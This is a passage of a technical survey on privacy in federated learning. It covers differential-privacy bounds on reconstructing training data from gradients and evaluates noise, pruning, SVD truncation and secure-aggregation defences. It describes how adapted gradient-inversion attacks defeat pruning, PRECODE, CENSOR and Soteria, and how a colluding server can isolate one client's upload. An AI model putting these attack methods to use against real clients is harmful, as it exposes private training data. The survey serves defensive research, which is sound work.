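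Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, put a scale on the difference. They measure privacy with ρ, the parameter of a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy. For one Gaussian release ρ = C²/(2σ²), and successive releases add. A given ρ implies an ε of at most ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), so ρ = 1.05 corresponds to ε = 8. Their attacker knows every training record except one and tries to rebuild the missing one. The argument has three steps:

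1. The guarantee caps the information that the release carries about the missing record at ρ nats, a unit equal to 1.44 bits.
2. No calculation on the release can add information about the record.
3. An accurate copy must carry a minimum amount of information about the original, and this minimum grows with the number of independent values in the original.

For an input of d independent Gaussian values, the result simplifies to

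(attacker's error) / (error from guessing the average) ≥ e^(−2ρ/d)

where both errors are expected squared errors. The next table applies this to one release with C = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The membership column gives the best possible accuracy when a record is as likely to be in the batch as not.

| σ | ρ | ε | Best membership guess | Minimum relative error, d = 3,072 | Minimum relative error, d = 50 |
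|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 59% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.69 | 1.05 | 8 | 77% | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.22 | 10 | 31 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 0.07 | 100 | 168 | 100% | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 1,000 | 1,215 | 100% | 0.52 | 0.00 |

At σ = 0.22, the attacker can be almost certain that a record was used. But if the input has 3,072 independent values, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the attacker can barely reconstruct it better than by guessing the average. A client that cares only about preventing reconstruction could add about a tenth of the noise that hides membership at ε = 2.2.

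Real photographs have fewer than 3,072 independent values, because neighbouring pixels are alike. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues prove that for data confined to s dimensions, the boundary moves to a ρ of about s. Nobody knows the right s for a given collection of photographs, and the last two columns show how much the boundary depends on it. Balunović and colleagues recovered CIFAR-10 images at 22 dB with σ = 0.1. For a gradient of length 1, that is ρ = 50, which would rule out recovery this accurate if pixels were independent. Their clients hadn't clipped, so the gradients may also have been much longer than 1, which would make ρ higher.

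The boundary is sharp at least for linear regression, where Cairney-Leeming and colleagues give an attack that succeeds once ρ is well above d. The lower bound on the error holds for any private procedure, including the training of deep networks.

Earlier theory suggested the same conclusion. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) bounded the chance that an attacker's copy is within a given distance of the original, but their bound depends on the attacker's chance of guessing that closely beforehand, which is hard to compute for natural data. The Cramér–Rao analysis of Guo and colleagues (2022) rules out reconstruction only for privacy budgets up to about the logarithm of the range of the inputs. Hayes and colleagues (2023) tightened the bounds for particular mechanisms. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) derives limits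 on all three risks from one description of the mechanism, using exact accounting for DP-SGD.

*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) comes closest to a method for choosing the noise. It computes a limit on reconstruction before training from the sampling rates and noise multipliers, without using ε or the size of the network. The limit also accounts for what an attacker could guess from the data distribution alone. An operator could pick a tolerable reconstruction error and work back to the noise multiplier z, but would need a good estimate of how varied the private data are.

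Large privacy budgets may still offer some protection in practice. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues cite work in which training with ε well above 1,000 resisted membership attacks better than defences with no privacy guarantee. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), however, tested a reconstruction attack on models trained on as few as ten images. Stopping the attack took very noisy DP-SGD, which badly damaged the model, even though the attacker was weaker than the one the theory assumes.

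Federated clients can be in the same position. A client that uploads the clipped gradient of one image at ρ = 10 adds noise with σ = 0.22. For a ResNet-18, this noise vector has a length of about 740. The server would have to average about 550,000 such clients to reduce the noise to the length of the gradient. If the clients used secure aggregation and each added only its share of the noise, about 740 would be enough.

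## Can the same protection cost less accuracy?

Plain noise treats all gradient entries alike, although they differ in how much they reveal and how much they matter for training. Newer defences add noise more selectively or alter the gradient in other ways, and nearly all of them outperform plain noise in the papers that introduced them. These results are weak evidence if the attacker did not account for the defence, or if the researchers compared it with plain noise at a single, badly chosen level. A new defence may also have its own settings to choose in place of σ.

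| Defence | Did the attacker adapt? | Comparison noise | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' uneven noise | no | several levels, one learning rate | overall scale, cap per entry |
| Wang and colleagues' Outpost | only in a later outside test | one level | four parameters |
| Wei and colleagues' shrinking noise | no | one level, eight clipping bounds | starting and final noise, shape of the decline, clipping bound |
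| Pruning | yes, and the defence failed | one level per dataset | share of entries to remove |
| Truncation, from *SVDefense* | partly | one level per dataset | one parameter |

### Noise placed by sensitivity

Chen and colleagues used their lower bound on the attacker's error to decide how much noise each entry should get. For entry i, let gᵢ be its value, vᵢ the variance of its noise, and aᵢ the length of ∂gᵢ/∂x, which measures how strongly the entry responds to the private input. Noise makes the progress of each training step vary at random, and to first order the variance of that progress is proportional to Σgᵢ²vᵢ. They cap this sum at a budget C. The attacker's information about the input is Σaᵢ²/vᵢ, and the bound on the reconstruction error is highest when this sum is lowest. The best allocation follows in three steps:

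1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives (Σaᵢ²/vᵢ)(Σgᵢ²vᵢ) ≥ (Σaᵢ|gᵢ|)².
2. The second factor is at most C, so the information is at least (Σaᵢ|gᵢ|)²/C.
3. The information reaches this minimum only if aᵢ²/vᵢ is the same multiple of gᵢ²vᵢ for every entry, which means

vᵢ = λ · aᵢ / |gᵢ|

where the budget determines λ. An entry that responds strongly to the input tells the attacker a lot, so it gets more noise. A large entry steers the training step, so it gets less.

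If two entries respond equally to the input (a = 1) and have values of 1 and 0.1, uniform noise with a variance of 0.01 leaves the attacker with information of 200. For the same training budget, the formula assigns variances of 0.009 and 0.092, which reduces the information to 120. The improvement depends on how far the aᵢ are from being proportional to the |gᵢ|. If they are exactly proportional, uniform noise is already optimal.

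Noise does most of its harm through curvature, which the budget leaves out, and that harm grows with the total variance. In the example, the total variance rises fivefold, from 0.02 to 0.10. If the budget capped Σhᵢvᵢ instead, where hᵢ is the curvature along weight i, the same three steps would make vᵢ proportional to aᵢ/√hᵢ, and vᵢ would no longer depend on the size of the gradient entry. Chen and colleagues left curvature out partly so that the defence would not depend on the learning rate.

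The exact theorem averages aᵢ² and gᵢ² over the whole data distribution, which takes too much computation. Chen and colleagues use the values for the client's current data instead. Storing every derivative for a 32 × 32 image would still take about 3,000 times the memory of the model, so they nudge the input in ten random directions, record how each gradient entry changes, and average the squares. With ten directions, the estimate of aᵢ² is typically off by about 45%. Entries with gᵢ = 0 would get infinite noise, so they recommend a cap. The printed algorithm also squares aᵢ, unlike the theorem, so the experiments may have tested a different allocation from the one Chen and colleagues proved optimal.

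They tested the defence with four simulated clients and Geiping's cosine attack. On MNIST, uneven and uniform noise of the same "scale" protected the digits about equally, but the model learned faster with uneven noise. On CIFAR-10, uneven noise gave a lower training loss for a given reconstruction error, and the difference was larger at heavier noise. They measured the trade-off by training loss after five updates on one small batch and reported no test accuracy.

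Comparing uneven and uniform noise at equal scale is biased towards uneven noise. Chen and colleagues define the scale as √(Σvᵢ²), where vᵢ is the variance of the noise on entry i, and for a given scale the total variance is largest when the noise is uniform. Uneven noise therefore adds less noise in total, which could by itself explain the faster learning. Chen and colleagues' plots of training loss against reconstruction error avoid this problem, but the attack they used was weak. On CIFAR-10 it failed above a scale of 0.001. For uniform noise on their network of 2.9 million weights, that scale corresponds to a σ of about 0.0008, less than a hundredth of the level at which Balunović and colleagues still recovered CIFAR-10 images.

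The attack also weighted every gradient entry equally, which is why Chen and colleagues chose it. An attacker who knew the rule for setting the noise would divide each entry's mismatch by its noise variance, and so rely more on the entries with little noise. The lower bound also applies to this attacker, but it is too loose to predict how well the attack would work. Chen and colleagues name the computation their method requires as a key limitation, and suggest setting the noise per layer or updating it less often.

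### Outpost

Wang and colleagues place their noise on the large entries instead. Outpost works inside the client's local training, and at local step i the client does the following:

1. It perturbs the gradient with probability 1/(1 + βi), and always at the first step.
2. In each layer, it sets the smallest 80% of the entries to zero.
3. It selects the 40% of entries with the highest empirical Fisher information, which here amounts to the squared gradient.
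4. It adds Gaussian noise to those entries, with a standard deviation of λ times the variance of the layer's weights.

The probability falls because leakage drops as a client takes more local steps. With β = 0.1, a client that takes 80 steps adds noise to about 22 of them. The weight variance is included because Wang and colleagues found that widely spread starting weights leak more.

Outpost lowered the final accuracy by 3.3% on EMNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.5% and 16.9% for the Laplacian noise tested, and added less than 4% to the training time. Against the cosine attack on single images, both defences cut the SSIM on CIFAR-10 from 0.99 to about 0.03. Pruning 80% of the gradient entries did the same without any noise, so Outpost's noise may have contributed nothing there. The noise did help on EMNIST, where pruning alone left an SSIM of 0.32, compared with 0.02 for Outpost.

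The comparison used Gaussian noise at only one level, the highest of the four that Zhu and colleagues tested in 2019. That level already reduced the copies to static, so a lower one might have protected the images with a smaller loss of accuracy.

The accuracy and protection figures also apply to different amounts of noise. Wang and colleagues measured protection with the widely spread starting weights, whose variance is 0.083, so with λ = 0.8 the noise has σ = 0.067. They measured accuracy under ordinary training conditions, presumably with PyTorch's default weights. For a layer with 100 inputs, the default variance is 0.0033, so σ is 0.0027, which is 25 times smaller. With 1,000 inputs, σ is 250 times smaller.

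An independent test in *SVDefense* supports this reading. Outpost kept accuracy close to that of an undefended ResNet-18, but a cosine attack still recovered handwritten characters at 23.3 dB with an SSIM of 0.82. Gaussian noise at a scale of 0.03 reduced the quality of the recovered images to 12.1 dB under the same attack. The 2024 journal version of the Outpost paper, by Wang and colleagues, keeps the original settings and accuracy figures.

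### Noise that shrinks during training

Wei and colleagues vary the noise over time instead of across entries. Their clients clip each example's gradient, layer by layer, to a length C and add noise at every local step. Ordinary DP-SGD would keep the noise at zC, where z is the noise multiplier. Wei and colleagues use zS instead, where S is the length of the longest clipped gradient in the current batch, so the noise shrinks as the gradients do. A second version also lowers z from 15 to 4.85 over the run. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

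| Dataset | No privacy | Fixed noise | Noise follows S | Noise follows S, z also falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.0 | 95.6 | 97.9 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.4 | 63.3 | 64.5 | 64.6 |
| LFW faces | 69.5 | 64.9 | 68.3 | 68.4 |
| Adult (census records) | 84.3 | 82.4 | 83.8 | 84.7 |

Most of the gain comes from S. Lowering the multiplier adds only 0.1 to 0.9 points, even with the best of four schedules.

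The comparison was fair to the fixed-noise baseline in one respect, because Wei and colleagues tried eight values of C from 0.1 to 32 and used one that was best or nearly best for every dataset. In the same test, fixed noise at C = 32 cut MNIST accuracy to 25%, while noise that followed S still gave 97.6%. An operator whose noise follows S can therefore set C high without tuning it carefully. Another advantage is that an unusual example with a long gradient raises the noise that hides it.

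But the comparison holds ε equal, which is not the same as equal protection. Wei and colleagues compute ε from z, the sampling rate and the number of steps, so a run that adds far less noise gets the same ε of 0.82 on MNIST. The calculation requires a limit that holds for every possible record, but S depends on the records in the batch. The noise level therefore reveals information about those records, as in Ren and Zhang's NODE defence. Their proof also assumes a strongly convex loss and noise with a density proportional to e^(−β‖μ‖), which is not Gaussian.

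With z = 6 and C = 4, the printed algorithm adds noise with a fixed standard deviation of 24 to every entry of a gradient whose norm is at most 4 in each layer. The reported accuracy, within five points of non-private training, seems unlikely with that much noise, so the experiments may have used less.

Wei and colleagues attacked the gradients of the first local step with ordinary gradient matching, limited to 300 iterations and without a learned image prior. On MNIST, the root mean square error was 0.94 with their defence and 0.70 when clients added noise only to the finished update. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a plain grey picture is off by at most 0.5, so both attacks failed completely and the gap between the two errors is meaningless. The informative result is that the attack succeeded within nine iterations against two rival methods that lower the clipping bound during training. Wei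 and colleagues attributed this to too little noise in the early rounds. Noise that shrinks is safe only if it starts high enough, so the operator still has to find a protective starting level.

### Pruning and random zeroing

Pruning seems to offer a better trade-off between protection and accuracy than noise, because small gradient entries matter little for training. However, the attacker can see which entries are zero. *SVDefense* tests five defences on MNIST, first with the standard cosine attack and then with the same attack adapted to each defence. The attack adapted to pruning sets the same entries of the guessed gradient to zero before comparing it with the pruned gradient.

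| Defence | Standard attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning the smallest 90% | 12.9 dB | 36.1 dB |
| Pruning the smallest 75% and the largest 5% | 9.7 dB | 35.6 dB |
| Soteria, which prunes one layer | 10.8 dB | 38.7 dB |
| PRECODE, which adds a random layer | 3.6 dB | 57.4 dB |
| CENSOR, which sends a random gradient perpendicular to the true one | 8.2 dB | 16.4 dB |

Soteria, Sun and colleagues' method, loses its protection against an attacker who knows about it. PRECODE fails because the attacker can search for its random numbers along with the image. CENSOR was active only for the first five epochs, so the attacker waited until those had passed.

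Gradient dropout sets entries to zero at random instead of by size. If the client keeps a share p of the entries and divides them by p, the average gradient stays correct, and the added error has a squared length of ‖g‖²(1 − p)/p. Unlike the penalty from Gaussian noise, this error doesn't grow with the number of parameters, and it shrinks as the gradient does. But the surviving entries are exact, and Chen and colleagues note that accurate reconstruction is possible in principle whenever they outnumber the input values. A ResNet-18 that drops 99.9% of its entries still sends 11,000 numbers, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Kim and Park's random masking works on the same principle, as does the random zeroing that Balunović and colleagues tested, which added only about 1 dB of protection.

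Chen and colleagues also applied their sensitivity rule to pruning. Removing 80% of the entries by their rule protected MNIST digits about as well as ordinary 90% pruning, and the model learned faster. Again, the attacker did not adapt to the defence. The rule in their printed theorem is to remove the entries with the lowest ratio of sensitivity to size, but the proof requires removing those with the highest.

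Adding noise to only some entries can have the same weakness. In a small CIFAR-10 experiment in *SVDefense*, Laplacian noise on the smallest 80% of the entries gave better accuracy and a higher reconstruction error than noise on the largest 20%. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' formula and conflicts with Outpost's choice to add noise to the large entries. However, the standard attack tried to match all the entries, including the noisy ones. An attacker who discarded the noisy 80% would face the same problem as with ordinary pruning, which the adapted attack defeated.

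### Truncating the gradient

*SVDefense*, which appeared at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, proposes a defence that changes every gradient entry without adding random numbers. The client treats each layer's gradient as a matrix and uses singular value decomposition to split it into a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. It sends only as many of the strongest patterns as it needs to cover a share T of the matrix's total squared size. T is lower for clients whose gradients are concentrated in a few patterns, because such clients tend to hold data from few classes and to leak more. The client sets T = 1 − e^(−βE), where E measures how evenly the size is spread over the patterns and the operator chooses β.

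On CIFAR-10, truncation and Gaussian noise at a scale of 0.03 protected single images about equally against the cosine attack, at 12.5 and 12.8 dB respectively. Only the noise lowered accuracy in a speech-command task with 48 clients per round, where the model scored 78.0% without a defence, 79.9% with truncation and 53.5% with Gaussian noise.

Truncation beats undefended training there partly because the server also gives more weight to clients with balanced data. This weighting is unrelated to hiding images, and the runs with noise did not use it. The researchers also tested only one noise level per dataset, so they may have overstated the 24-point loss from noise.

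In a harder test, the attacker had data like the client's, applied the defence to its own gradients, and trained a neural network to turn the defended gradients back into images. The noise scale was 0.1, and the images came from CIFAR-10.

| Defence | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Outpost | 17.1 dB | 0.34 |
| Gaussian noise | 15.9 dB | 0.25 |
| Laplacian noise | 15.6 dB | 0.24 |
| Truncation | 14.3 dB | 0.15 |

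The trained attacker recovered better copies from gradients with Gaussian noise at a scale of 0.1 than the cosine attack did at 0.03, probably because it had learned what CIFAR-10 images look like. *SVDefense* calls an attacker with such data unrealistic, but attackers could often train on public collections of faces or chest X-rays. Truncation leads Gaussian noise by 1.6 dB. The paper gives no accuracy for noise at 0.1, so truncation's accuracy advantage at this level of protection is unknown. It is probably large on speech commands, where noise at 0.03 had already lowered accuracy by 24 points.

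Truncation does make tuning easier. The researchers used β = 0.3 on all four of their main datasets, while the noise scale had to rise from 0.03 to 0.5 for the body-movement dataset. T is a share of the gradient's size, so it adjusts to large and small gradients. However, they searched for a good β only on CIFAR-10, and they recommend repeating the search for other applications.

Truncation should fail completely when a network begins with a fully connected layer and the gradient comes from one image. That layer's weight gradient is the output errors multiplied by the input, which is a single pattern. The client always sends at least one pattern, so it sends this gradient unchanged, which would reveal the image up to a scale factor. The tests used mostly convolutional networks, where only the last layer is exposed in this way.

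Adding noise also takes computing time. On two small Nvidia boards, drawing the random numbers made local training two to three times slower, while truncation, which runs once per round, added little time on most tasks.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides each client's upload from the server altogether. In the standard protocol, which Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number for every gradient entry. One client adds the number to its upload and the other subtracts it.

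Suppose three clients hold the values 2, 5 and 1. Clients 1 and 2 share the secret 40, clients 1 and 3 share −7, and clients 2 and 3 share 13. They upload 2 + 40 − 7 = 35, 5 − 40 + 13 = −22 and 1 + 7 − 13 = −5. The uploads add up to 8, the correct total, because each secret is added once and subtracted once. Real protocols use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so a masked value by itself reveals nothing about the original. Apart from rounding, the masks don't reduce accuracy. *SVDefense* describes cryptographic methods as too slow for small devices, but its speed tests don't include one.

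The server still sees the sum, which amounts to the gradient of one large batch. If eight clients each send the gradient of 16 images, the sum covers 128 images. Gradient matching recovers images poorly from batches of that size, but Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack can still recover nearly all of them if the network starts with a fully connected layer. The server would then have the images without knowing whose they were. A server that controls 99 of the 100 participants can also subtract their uploads from the sum to isolate the last one. Wei and colleagues point out that cryptography does not protect against an intruder on the client's device, who can read the gradients before the client masks them.

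Noise is therefore still useful, but each client needs to add only its share. Suppose 100 clients want noise of σ = 0.01 to cover every image. Without secure aggregation, each must add noise of 0.01 to its own upload, which leaves noise of 0.001 in the averaged gradient. With secure aggregation, each client adds only 0.001. The noise in the sum is then 0.01, and every image's gradient appears in the sum at full size, so the protection is the same, but the noise in the averaged gradient falls to 0.0001. For a ResNet-18 gradient of length 1, this raises the cosine between the noisy and the true average from 0.29 to 0.95.

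The reduction in noise depends on the other clients adding their share. If half of them secretly work with the server, it can subtract their noise, leaving 71% of the intended level. Clients can guard against this by assuming that only 50 of the 100 are honest and adding noise of 0.0014 each. The noise in the average is then 0.00014, still about a seventh of what it would be without secure aggregation.
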